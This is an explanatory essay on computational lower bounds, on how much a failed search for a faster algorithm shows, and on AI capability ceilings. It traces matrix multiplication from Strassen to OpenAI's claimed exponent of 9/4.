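# Does the lack of a known faster method show a limit? Algorithms, lower bounds and ceilings on AI capability

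## Upper bounds, lower bounds and what a ceiling is

Computational complexity theory studies how much work a task takes. Some of its results are about a particular method, such as how many steps one program needs to sort a million names. Others are about the task itself, and state how much work any program would have to do, including programs that nobody has written. Results about tasks are far harder to get, and in everyday argument people tend to skip them. They argue instead that there is no faster method because experts have looked for one for decades without finding it. People reason in much the same way about artificial intelligence when they take the failures of today's systems as a sign of what AI can never do. The inference is sometimes sound and sometimes badly wrong, depending on what supports the claim that something cannot be done.

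Matrix multiplication is a good test case for this question. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly to process graphics, run scientific calculations and train AI systems (Infobae, *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática*, 2026). Researchers have looked for faster methods since 1969. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released an AI-generated proof that a much faster method exists, at least for enormous matrices (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). On 24 November it released another proof which, if correct, rules out anything faster still. Human mathematicians have since confirmed the October result, but not the November one.

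### Problems, methods and cost

A computational problem is a rule that fixes the correct output for every permitted input. Multiplying two matrices is one example, and sorting a list is another. A method, or algorithm, is a list of steps that produces the correct output for every permitted input. Larger inputs take more steps, so computer scientists write the number of steps as a function of the input size, n. For square matrices, n is the number of rows. The product of two such matrices has n² entries, and the textbook method uses n multiplications for each, or n³ in all.

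| n | n² | n^2.25 | n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | about 178 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 5.6 million | 1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | about 32 trillion | 1 million trillion |

At a billion operations a second, the computations in the bottom row would take about 17 minutes, 9 hours and 32 years. Making the n³ method ten times faster would cut the 32 years to about three, which is still far longer than 9 hours, and the gap widens as n grows. Theorists therefore mostly study asymptotic running time, which is how fast the running time grows once n is large, and ignore constant factors such as this tenfold speedup.

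For matrices, a single number captures it, the matrix multiplication exponent, written ω (omega). Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, define ω as the infimum of the exponents that methods achieve, meaning that methods can get arbitrarily close to ω but not below it. The claim that ω = 9/4 therefore has two parts, which IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out separately. For any exponent above 2.25, such as 2.26, some method stays within a constant times n^2.26 for all large enough n. For any exponent below 2.25, such as 2.24, no method achieves the corresponding bound, whatever the constant.

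### Bounds, gaps and models

An upper bound is a guarantee that some method can do a task using at most a stated amount of resources. A lower bound is a proof that every method, known or unknown, needs at least a stated amount. The gap is the distance between the best upper bound and the best lower bound.

The textbook rule for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, and later proofs showed that six are not enough, so seven is the minimum. For 3-by-3 matrices, the best known method of the same type takes 23, and Markus Bläser proved that at least 19 are necessary. Nobody knows whether 22 would be enough, so no one can yet claim that 23 is the minimum.

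These terms can mislead when applied to capability, because the directions reverse. An upper bound on the computation a problem needs shows what is achievable, so it sets a floor under performance, while a lower bound on that computation sets a ceiling.

Every lower bound holds only within a model of computation, which specifies the operations a method may use and how much each one counts toward the total. The 3-by-3 figures above are for methods that never rely on x times y being equal to y times x. This restriction is useful because the fast methods for large matrices treat blocks of numbers as single entries, and those blocks are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. A method that only needs to multiply 3-by-3 matrices of ordinary numbers can drop the restriction, and then 21 multiplications are enough.

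OpenAI's November preprint depends on its model in the same way. Its main theorem, as Maier describes it, concerns arithmetic circuits, which add, subtract, multiply and divide. The preprint claims that for every n from 2 upwards, such a circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. OpenAI also wrote a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. That version counts every operation and leaves out division. Maier thinks the difference matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that one can usually remove divisions without changing it.

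Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that these circuits work on symbols instead of particular numbers, and that their answer has to be exactly right in every position. So the theorem would not cover methods that return approximate answers, manipulate the binary digits of the entries, or work only on matrices consisting mostly of zeros.

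### One example against every possible method

A single example proves an upper bound. Somebody writes down a method, and others check that it gives the right answer and count its steps. How the inventor found it doesn't matter. A proof that a method exists is also enough, even if it doesn't write the method out. OpenAI's October proof was of this kind, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then supplied an explicit algorithm with the same exponent. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gave a version of the proof that works over every field (a number system with the four usual operations), and Doğan and colleagues gave another. After checks like these, later discoveries can improve the upper bound but can't overturn it.

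A lower bound must hold for every possible method, including those not yet discovered. Failed attempts to find a faster method cannot prove a lower bound, because there are infinitely many methods to try. The proof must rely on the task and the model of computation, which are all that the methods have in common. In the simplest case, the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries and any method must produce all of them, so ω is at least 2.

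Until November it was also about as far as anyone had got. Maier points out that later results, such as Bläser's bound of 2.5n², raised only the constant and left the exponent at 2. Scott Aaronson, a complexity researcher, was therefore less surprised by the figure 2.25 than by the prospect of a proof of any exponent above 2, Kasanmascheff reports.

One can go further by supposing that a fast method exists and deriving something impossible from it. OpenAI's preprint does this by arguing that a method that beat 9/4 would let someone shrink certain networks, which test whether a list contains repeated words, below the minimum size set by a separate lower bound. The argument is 111 pages long and relies on other new manuscripts, so checking it is different from checking an algorithm.

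On 30 November Maier knew of no independent run of the Lean check and no public assessment by a specialist. By early December two complexity theorists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, had read the preprint and singled out an intermediate step as a major result in its own right, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* still described confirmation as pending. According to Kasanmascheff, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the exponent is 2. Sun's claim and the preprint's cannot both be right if they concern the same model of computation. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026), which builds on the bound, lists it as an assumption.

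A barrier, which is easily mistaken for a lower bound, is a proof that one family of techniques cannot pass a certain point. For example, Amanov and colleagues proved that no combination of the ingredients of the October argument can give an exponent below 9/4. In October, one could accept their proof and still expect some other technique to reach 2.

### Four claims that sound alike

"It can't be done any faster" may stand for any of these:

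- No faster method is known.
- Nobody will find one soon.
- No faster method exists.
- No faster method exists that would matter in practice.

The claim that no faster method is known describes the literature at a particular time, so it needs a date. Readers can check it by searching the literature and asking specialists. The claim that no known method beats an exponent of about 2.371 was accurate in August 2026 and out of date by October.

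The claim that nobody will soon find a faster method is a forecast. The evidence for it is the pace of past progress, the number of people searching and the tools they have. Between 1990 and August 2026, the record exponent for matrix multiplication fell from 2.3755 to 2.3712, roughly a thousandth per decade. Anyone extrapolating from that trend would have missed the drop of 0.12 a few weeks later. It would be unfair to call such a forecast foolish, but it assumed that the searchers and their tools would stay much the same.

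The claim that no faster method exists is a mathematical claim within a model, and only a lower bound can prove it. Expert opinion is weaker evidence and can err in either direction. Many researchers expected ω to be 2, so they believed in faster methods that nobody had found. "It's hard to distinguish scientific thinking from wishful thinking," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021), adding that he wanted the exponent to be two because it is beautiful. If the November preprint is right, the researchers who expected ω to be 2 were wrong.

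Whether a faster method would matter in practice depends on the problem sizes and machines people use. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* treats the growth of cost as n runs towards infinity as a question of principle, and IT之家 lists constant factors, memory access, parallel computing and hardware as other things that matter in real use. A method that is faster for large enough n can still be useless in practice. For example, an n^2.25 method with a constant factor of a million (an invented figure) would overtake the n³ method only beyond n = 100 million.

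Conversely, a proved lower bound on the exponent can leave room for savings at ordinary sizes. For matrices with 1,000 rows, OpenAI's claimed bound requires only about 2.8 million multiplications or divisions, while the textbook method uses a billion. Below roughly 625 rows, Bläser's older bound is stronger. Neither bound rules out halving the number of operations at such sizes.

If no faster method exists, then none is known and nobody will find one. People mostly argue in reverse, inferring that no faster method exists because nobody has found one, and that inference needs separate support.

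### Three kinds of capability ceiling

A capability ceiling is an upper limit on how well AI can do a task. The limit may belong to the task, to a way of building AI, or to one existing model. A limit on the task applies to every system, and a limit on a way of building AI applies to every model built that way. A narrower limit does not imply a broader one. When a model fails, the cause may be the task, the design, the training or a clumsy prompt.

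Matrix multiplication is again an example of a ceiling on the task. If OpenAI's lower bound is correct, no AI system will find an exact arithmetic method with an exponent below 2.25. Evidence about such a ceiling has to come from proof, because test scores describe only the systems that were tested.

Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) gives an example of a ceiling on one way of building AI. It reports mathematical bounds on how well transformers, the neural networks behind most large language models, can solve problems that require combining the answers to several sub-problems. A typical problem is a riddle that gives 15 clues about five houses and asks who owns the zebra. An ordinary computer program can solve it by trying the combinations, so the limit clearly doesn't come from the task.

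The evidence needed here is a proof about the design and a check that the systems people build meet the proof's assumptions, which they may not. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues drew their conclusion about models trained only to predict the next word, and the same article mentions that researchers had some success in pushing transformers past the proved limits. The wrong answers her team collected from chatbots of the time show how those chatbots performed, but they don't prove a limit on the design.

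The ceiling of an existing model can be higher than it seems, as it was for GPT-5.5 Pro. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that a newer, unnamed internal model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how a mathematician soon got GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the result. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports a November study in the journal PNAS in which GPT-5.5 Pro reproduced it autonomously in eight attempts.

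Evidence about a ceiling like this comes from elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, further training or more computing time to get a model to show what it can do. One success shows that the model can do the task with that much help, while a failure shows only that those attempts were not enough. Even a success needs careful interpretation here, because anyone who asks a model to repeat a known disproof already knows that the conjecture is false, and the people who first tried the problem did not.

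## How much a failed search proves

The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes n² small multiplications. In the autumn of 1960, at a seminar he ran at Moscow State University, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that every method needs on the order of n² steps. He had no proof. According to the University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, he reasoned that the school method was about 4,000 years old, and someone would have found a better one by then if it existed. Gashkov and Sergeev (2020) note in their survey, *Multiplication*, that many others also believed the school method was optimal.

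Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student at the seminar, refuted the conjecture in less than a week. He told the story in *The complexity of computations* (1995), quoted by the University of Seville. He had been trying to prove Kolmogorov right, but the scheme from which he planned to derive a lower bound turned out to be a faster algorithm. When he explained this to Kolmogorov after the next meeting, Kolmogorov was "very agitated". At the following meeting, Kolmogorov presented the method himself and ended the seminar. He also wrote the paper, which came out in 1962 under the names of Karatsuba and Ofman. Karatsuba learned of it when the reprints arrived, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*.

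Multiplying 47 by 86 the school way takes four products: 4 × 8 = 32, 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 8 = 56 and 7 × 6 = 42. The 32 counts hundreds, the 24 and 56 count tens, and the 42 counts units, so the answer is 3,200 + 800 + 42 = 4,042. Karatsuba noticed that only the sum of 24 and 56 is needed, and that one more multiplication gives it once 32 and 42 are known. The differences between the digits of each number are 7 − 4 = 3 and 8 − 6 = 2, and their product is 6. Adding 32 and 42 to this gives 80, the sum of the middle products, because (7 − 4) × (8 − 6) expands to 56 + 24 − 42 − 32.

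This takes three multiplications instead of four, plus some extra additions and subtractions, which take relatively little time when the numbers are long. For longer numbers, one splits the digits of each number into two halves, treats each half as a single digit, and uses the trick again on the smaller products. Four-digit numbers then need nine single-digit multiplications instead of 16. Doubling the length triples the work, whereas the school method quadruples it, so the work for n-digit numbers grows as n^1.585 (2^1.585 is about 3). Multiplying two thousand-digit numbers takes under 57,000 single-digit multiplications, according to Scientific American, compared with a million for the school method.

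In *Multiplication of two numbers is easy, right?* (The Conversation), the mathematician David Harvey calls Kolmogorov's reasoning a superb example of the "argument from ignorance", the fallacy of treating a claim as true because nobody has shown it to be false. But people are often right to reason this way. Someone who empties a drawer without finding a passport can conclude that it isn't there. The drawer case differs from Kolmogorov's conjecture in how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find.

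### From a failed search to a probability

Suppose that someone starts out giving probability h to the claim that no faster method exists. Researchers then search and find nothing. The detection probability, d, is the chance that their search would have found a faster method if one existed. If no such method exists, the search is certain to fail. If one does, the search fails with probability 1 − d. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that no faster method exists:

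h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − d))

Suppose that 50 out of 100 problems have a faster method that nobody has found yet, so h = 0.5. If d = 0.2, researchers find the faster method for 10 of those 50 problems and miss it for 40. They fail on 90 problems in all, and 50 of those have no faster method. A failed search therefore raises the probability that no faster method exists only from 0.5 to 50/90, or about 0.56. If d = 0.9, researchers find 45 of the faster methods and miss five. Then 50 of the 55 failures are on problems with no faster method, so the probability rises to about 0.91.

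| Detection probability d | Start at h = 0.1 | Start at h = 0.5 | Start at h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

The conclusion depends a good deal on the starting probability, h. After the same thorough search (d = 0.9), a person who began at 0.1 is close to undecided, while a person who began at 0.9 is almost sure that no faster method exists. One can base h partly on how often similar beliefs have proved wrong. People who disagree on h may still agree on the strength of the evidence, because a failed search multiplies the odds that no faster method exists by 1/(1 − d), whatever h is. That factor is 1.25 when d is 0.2 and 10 when d is 0.9.

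Unless we were already certain that no faster method exists, a failed search can make us certain only if it could not have missed one. That can happen when there are finitely many possible methods and a computer checks them all, but then the search amounts to a proof.

### Fifty searchers with one idea

People who make this kind of argument usually point to the number of experts who have tried. Suppose fifty people work on a problem independently, and each has a 5 percent chance of finding a faster method if one exists. The chance that all fifty miss it is 0.95^50, or about 0.08. So d, the chance that at least one of them finds it, is about 0.92, and someone who started with a 0.5 probability that no faster method exists should now be at about 0.93.

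Suppose that all fifty learned the same technique and use nothing else, and that the technique has only a 30 percent chance of containing a faster method if one exists. If it does contain one, the fifty will probably find it, as before. If it doesn't, all of them will fail. The detection probability d is now 0.3 × 0.92, or about 0.28, and the posterior (the probability after the evidence) that no faster method exists is only 0.58. Even with a million searchers, d can't exceed 0.3 and the posterior can't exceed 0.59.

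Spreading the same people out helps more. If ten of them work on each of five techniques, and each technique has an independent 30 percent chance of containing a faster method, d rises to 0.47 and the posterior to 0.66. All these figures are invented, but they show why a head count can mislead, since fifty failures in one tradition may be little more evidence than a few.

Multiplication may be in this position today. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n × log n × log(log n) steps. They conjectured that n × log n steps would be enough and that no method could do better. According to Quanta Magazine, the conjecture came from a hunch that such a fundamental operation must have a more elegant limit than the one they had reached. In 2019 Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven described a method that takes on the order of n × log n steps, though it is faster only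 for numbers far too long to write down. Nobody has improved on that order, and Scientific American reports that theoretical computer scientists widely suspect nobody can.

Unlike Kolmogorov's conjecture, the suspicion that no method can beat n × log n has decades of work behind it. But Gashkov and Sergeev note that every new fast multiplication algorithm since the mid-1960s has used the discrete Fourier transform, which turns one large product into many small ones. The published attempts are therefore mostly evidence about what this transform can do, and much weaker evidence about methods that don't use it. Harvey writes in The Conversation that he would be very surprised if anyone beat n × log n, but he also reminds readers that Kolmogorov's conjecture turned out to be wrong.

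### What makes a search likely to succeed

Effort raises the detection probability only if people spend it on looking for a faster method. For most of those 4,000 years, people used the school method without trying to improve it. The University of Seville gives the example of Carl Friedrich Gauss, one of the greatest calculators, who never considered looking for something better because the method was good and people rarely had to multiply very long numbers. Kolmogorov in effect counted 4,000 years of use as 4,000 years of search. Probably very few people had asked whether n² could be beaten and then worked on it. When Kolmogorov put the question to a room of able mathematicians, one of them found a faster method within a week.

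The reward for finding a faster method matters for the same reason. Karatsuba's method has overheads, so it beats the school method only on long inputs. The programming language Python switches to it at around 630 decimal digits, according to Scientific American. Before computers, hardly anyone would have gained from finding it. A failed search deserves more weight when a faster method would have been worth a fortune for decades.

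A failed search is also stronger evidence when a discovery would be easy to check. Karatsuba's identity takes a minute to verify, so a student with no reputation could overturn a famous professor's conjecture in one conversation. If it had taken specialists a year to check, he might have struggled to get anyone to read it. Where checking is slow, some correct methods probably go unrecognised, and the search seems to have failed to everyone except the people who found them.

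Even published results can get lost. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5, then one of the company's newest models, had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", The Decoder reports. Bloom marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had turned up existing papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. (The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in 2026 was another matter, since that result was new.)

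The episode embarrassed OpenAI, but it also showed that lists of open problems can be out of date. Mathematicians had already solved these ten, but anyone relying on the list would have counted them as failures. This can happen when the relevant papers are scattered or when authors use different words for the same thing. Estimating how often results are lost would require a count of all the listed problems that somebody looked up, but the ten cases do show that d has two parts: the chance that someone finds a faster method, and the chance that the news reaches the person making the argument. If those are 0.9 and 0.7, then d is 0.63, and someone who started at 0.5 should end at 0.73 instead of 0.91. A thorough literature search can raise the second number with little effort, and AI systems are evidently useful for it.

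### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

A failed search raises the probability that there is nothing to find whenever d is above zero and h is strictly between 0 and 1. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which philosophers have often used in arguing about the general form of this inference, is therefore wrong if taken literally. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues, in a short passage reproduced on the economics site Econlib, that if seeing something would raise the probability of a hypothesis, then failing to see it must lower that probability by an amount that depends on how likely one was to see it.

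According to Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober therefore reads the slogan charitably, as a claim that absence of evidence is typically not *much* evidence of absence. In the formula, this means that d is usually small. Sober's reading fits Kolmogorov's conjecture well, but it fits less well where many people have searched hard, in different ways, for something easy to recognise.

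Sober also gives a fishing example that applies to searches sharing a technique. Someone nets a lake and catches only fish above a certain length. If shorter fish slip through the holes in the net, the catch would have looked the same whether all the fish in the lake were that long or only half of them were, so it is no evidence for one hypothesis over the other. Similarly, if a technique can't produce a certain kind of method, fifty failed searches using it are no evidence that no such method exists.

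He also argues that one should use the most detailed description of what happened. A fossil hunter who fails to find an intermediate between two species has usually found other fossils, which may or may not favour the view that the species have separate ancestors. Likewise, "nobody found a faster method" leaves out what people did find. A steady run of small improvements, or a proof that the favourite technique can go no further, is different evidence from finding nothing. Either could be evidence for or against a faster method, depending on the details.

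Strevens offers another reading of the slogan, on which absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. Evidence is objective in his sense only if the probability of the observation under each hypothesis is objective, and failed searches for faster algorithms rarely meet that condition.

 

A faster method, if one exists, could be easy or hard to find. It might fit on one line, like Karatsuba's identity, or it might need the 1,729-dimensional Fourier transforms that Harvey and van der Hoeven use. A search can have a high detection probability for one-line tricks and almost no chance of finding long constructions. Any single value of d therefore depends on a guess about what the missing method would look like, and two careful people can guess differently. A failed search is much stronger evidence against a simple faster method than against any faster method at all.

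In papers of 2004 and 2006, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford were the first to use Bayesian probability to measure the strength of arguments from ignorance. On such an account, this form of argument is not a fallacy. "This drug is safe, because no trial has found side effects" is a good argument after fifty large trials and a poor one after a single small trial. Kolmogorov's argument then counts as weak because few people had looked for a faster method. This diagnosis is more useful than Harvey's because it also shows what would have made the argument stronger. To apply the method, someone still has to supply a value for d.

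### The no alternatives argument

Physicists face a similar problem with string theory, a candidate for a fundamental theory of physics that may never be tested directly. Its supporters sometimes defend it by arguing that nobody has found a good alternative. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) examine this reasoning formally in *The No Alternatives Argument*. The argument is that if a theory meets several desirable conditions, and scientists have tried hard but failed to find another that does, there is some reason to believe the theory. Hartmann (2016), in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, maintains that ordinary Bayesian confirmation theory can handle the argument and that science needs no new methodology for it.

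In physics, the argument takes two steps. Failure to find alternatives to a theory suggests that there are few, and having few rivals makes the theory more likely to be right. Algorithms need only the first step, because the conclusion is just that no faster alternative exists. The inference is safer for algorithms in this respect.

The first step is also weak because scientists may fail to find a faster method when the problem is too hard for them. Let d be the chance that a search finds a faster method if one exists. Suppose that the problem is equally likely to be easy (d = 0.9) or hard (d = 0.1). One failed search raises the probability that no faster method exists from 0.5 to 0.67. A second failure would raise it to 0.80 if it counted as independent evidence. But the first failure also makes it more likely that any existing method is hard to find, so the second raises the probability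 only to 0.71, and each later failure adds even less.

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, objects that the supposed proof begs the question, because it can't convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical data. Under the formula, this sort of disagreement can persist because someone who is certain that there are always further alternatives has h = 0, and stays at 0 however many searches fail. That position is at least arguable in physics, since many theories can fit the same data. But it is a mistake to set h at 0 for every algorithmic task, because some tasks have a proved minimum, such as the seven multiplications for 2-by-2 matrices.

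Dawid (2017) argues in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* that non-empirical arguments can amount to significant confirmation when they resemble empirical confirmation in certain crucial respects. Similarly, the fact that nobody has found a faster algorithm is always some evidence of a limit, but showing that it is strong evidence requires independent information about the search, such as who looked, which techniques they used, and how they fared on comparable problems.

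### A new kind of searcher

The detection probability d is a property of a particular search, with its people, tools and habits, and not of the problem. When an AI system starts on an old problem, the earlier failures are still evidence that no faster method exists, but we can't use the old value of d to predict how the new search will go.

After the fifty searchers with one technique have failed, there is still a 42 percent chance that a faster method exists. If it does, there is a 97 percent chance that it lies outside their technique, since they would probably have found it inside. A fifty-first searcher with the same training therefore has about one chance in 1,500 of finding it. If an AI system can work outside the technique and would find a method there half the time, its chance of success is about one in five. The record of past failures is the same in both cases, so anyone who used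 the fifty-first searcher's chance to estimate the AI system's would be too low by a factor of about 300. The long plateau of the matrix multiplication exponent near 2.37 was a record of this kind by human searchers.

If the AI system fails as well, the probability that no faster method exists rises from 0.58 to 0.73. The size of that increase depends on the assumed one-half, and nobody knows the right figure for a real system. AI systems learn from what people have written, so they may share people's blind spots. A thousand runs of one model are also not a thousand independent searches, for the same reason that the fifty searchers were not independent.

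One could try to measure d by giving the system problems that have a known faster method and counting how often it finds one. But the system may remember the method from its training texts or look it up, as GPT-5 did with the Erdős papers. Problems that people solved only after the system's training ended are a fairer test, provided that it can't search the web. Even then, a low score may reflect poor elicitation.

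## Matrix multiplication: the search for a faster method, 1969 to 2026

Nine years after Karatsuba saved one multiplication in four for whole numbers, Volker Strassen saved one in eight for matrices. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The entries of their product are ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh, which take eight multiplications by the textbook method. Strassen used seven:

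- P1 = (a + d)(e + h)
- P2 = (c + d)e
- P3 = a(f − h)
- P4 = d(g − e)
- P5 = (a + b)h
- P6 = (c − a)(e + f)
- P7 = (b − d)(g + h)

The entries in the top row of the answer are P1 + P4 − P5 + P7 and P3 + P5. Those in the bottom row are P2 + P4 and P1 − P2 + P3 + P6. For example, the bottom left entry is P2 + P4 = ce + de + dg − de = ce + dg.

In each of the seven products, entries of the first matrix are on the left and entries of the second are on the right, and one can check the answer without swapping them. The letters can therefore represent blocks of numbers instead of single numbers. To multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, one cuts each into four 2-by-2 blocks and computes seven block products. Each block product takes seven multiplications, so the total is 49 instead of the usual 64.

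Each time the matrix size doubles, Strassen's method needs seven times as many multiplications, while the textbook method needs eight times as many. Getting from a single number to a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix takes ten doublings, so Strassen's method uses 7^10 multiplications, or about 282 million, while the textbook method uses 8^10, or about 1.07 billion. In general, Strassen's method uses 7^k multiplications for n × n matrices with n = 2^k, which equals n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807.

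The method also needs 18 additions and subtractions at each step, where the textbook method needs four. Applied down to single numbers at n = 1,024, it takes about 1.97 billion operations, only 8 percent fewer than the textbook method's 2.15 billion. At about a million rows, it takes a quarter as many operations as the textbook method. The additions don't affect the exponent because halving the blocks reduces the operations in each addition to a quarter but creates seven times as many subproblems, so most of the operations are on the smallest blocks. Davie and Stothers give the general rule in *Improved bound for complexity of matrix multiplication* (2013). If r products are enough for m-by-m blocks, then ω is at most log r / log m.

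Mathematicians say Strassen found his faster method while trying to prove the ordinary one optimal. Karatsuba described a similar experience of his own in print, but the story about Strassen usually comes second-hand, so it is weaker evidence about how such discoveries happen.

### The record of ω

In *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, Li (2026) divides the work since Strassen into finding new ways to turn an identity like the one above into a bound on ω, and finding better identities to use with existing methods. Most of the figures below come from a list in Zadeh (2026), *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, and the last two rows come from Li.

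| Who | Year | ω is at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen | 1969 | 2.8074 |
| Pan | 1978 | 2.796 |
| Bini, Capovani, Romani and Lotti | 1979 | 2.7799 |
| Schönhage | 1981 | 2.522 |
| Romani | 1982 | 2.517 |
| Coppersmith and Winograd | 1982 | 2.4956 |
| Strassen (laser method) | 1986 | 2.479 |
| Coppersmith and Winograd | 1990 | 2.3755 |
| Stothers | 2010 | 2.3737 |
| Vassilevska Williams | 2012 | 2.3729 |
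| Le Gall | 2014 | 2.3728639 |
| Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2021 | 2.3728596 |
| Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2023 | 2.371866 |
| Vassilevska Williams, Xu, Xu and Zhou | 2024 | 2.371552 |
| Alman and colleagues | 2025 | 2.371339 |
| Dupont and colleagues, with AlphaEvolve | August 2026 | 2.371177 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | 2.258 |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | 2.25 |

The method behind the 1979 entry computes an approximate answer and then removes the error. Suppose we have numbers x₀, x₁, …, x_q and y₀, y₁, …, y_q, and we want x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ for every i from 1 to q. Computing these directly takes 2q multiplications. Instead, we can choose a tiny number λ and multiply (x₀ + λxᵢ) by (y₀ + λyᵢ). Subtracting x₀y₀ and dividing by λ leaves x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ plus an error of λxᵢyᵢ. With x₀ = 2, x₁ = 3, y₀ = 5, y₁ = 7 and λ = 0.001, the result is 29.021, and the right answer is 29. Since x₀y₀ is the same for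 every i, the whole list takes q + 1 multiplications. Treating λ as a symbol instead of a number makes it possible to recover the exact answer, with too little extra work to affect the exponent.

In 1981 Arnold Schönhage found that computing two unrelated matrix products together can take fewer multiplications than computing them separately. A column of four numbers times a row of four numbers gives a 4-by-4 table and takes 16 multiplications. A row of nine numbers times a column of nine takes nine more. Schönhage needed only 17 for both, in the approximate sense. He also proved a rule for deriving bounds on ω from such combinations. Call the number of multiplications the textbook method uses for a product its volume, here 16 and 9. If r multiplications are enough for all the products together, then the sum of their volumes, each raised to the power ω/3, is at most r. Here 16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3)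 ≤ 17, which gives ω below about 2.55. With more elaborate combinations, he lowered the bound to 2.522.

### The laser method

Strassen's next method started from the sums x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀, for i from 1 to q. Computing them looks like multiplying the row (x₀, y₀) by a matrix whose two rows are the y's and the x's. For q = 3, that product has volume 6, and the approximate trick takes four multiplications. If this were a valid way to multiply matrices, then 6^(ω/3) ≤ 4, and ω would be below 2.322.

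But Li explains that the argument fails because it moves variables from one side of the multiplication to the other. The trick multiplies x₀ + λxᵢ by y₀ + λyᵢ. If x₀ and y₀ belong to the first matrix and the rest to the second, each sum mixes entries of both matrices, which gives wrong answers when the entries are blocks.

A more careful attempt keeps every variable on its own side and combines the task with itself. The middle part of the result is a q-by-q output table that receives two contributions, each a column times a row. Two such contributions normally add up to one larger matrix product, with q rows, q columns and an inner dimension of 2. Here they do not, because the first matrix's entries run down the output table in one contribution and across it in the other. Relabelling the output to correct the orientation of one contribution would reverse the other. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel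 Winograd described this obstacle in their 1990 paper and called the output indices "schizophrenic", because each is a row index in one contribution and a column index in the other.

Strassen's laser method separates the pieces instead of merging them. It combines many copies of the task into a large arrangement of blocks, each containing a small matrix product and three labels, i, j and k. Many blocks share inputs or outputs. Strassen scaled the variables so that each block is multiplied by λ^((i + j + k − ℓ)²) for a chosen number ℓ. The exponent is zero when i + j + k = ℓ and positive otherwise, so as λ approaches zero, only the blocks whose labels add up to ℓ remain. Any two labels of a remaining block determine the third, so no two of these blocks share inputs or outputs, and Schönhage's rule for bundles applies. Ten rounds produce 8^10 blocks, about 1.07 billion, of which 786,432 remain.

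If one could merge the pieces, the inequality would be 2^ω × q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³. Because of the loss, the laser method gives 2² × q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³, which is weaker whenever ω is above 2. The best choice, q = 5, gives ω ≤ 2.479. Quanta Magazine (2024) describes the laser method as Strassen's second big breakthrough, and every record for the next 40 years was based on it.

### Why progress slowed

Coppersmith and Winograd extended the method to a richer starting task, now named after them, and got 2.388. They then combined the task with itself and grouped the pieces differently, so that some small matrix products merged into larger ones, which gave 2.376. The new grouping exposed savings that the old one missed, though Li points out that one might not expect a change, since both analyses use powers of the same object.

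Later researchers did the same with higher powers, where there are far more ways to group the pieces and more losses to balance against the gains. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) report that with one more level of recursion, they had to choose 7 million parameters instead of about 25,000. The extra level lowered the best known exponent by 0.00016.

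Between 1969 and 1990 the record fell by 0.43, a hundred times as much as in the longer period from 1990 to August 2026. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2024), in *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication*, state that all bounds since 1986 came from the laser method, and Dupont and colleagues could still say this in August 2026. They improved the record by solving the same optimization problem better. Reformulating the problem and using methods from machine learning accounted for about 60 percent of their gain. The rest came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score well. AlphaEvolve improved the optimization program, so its contribution was still within the laser method.

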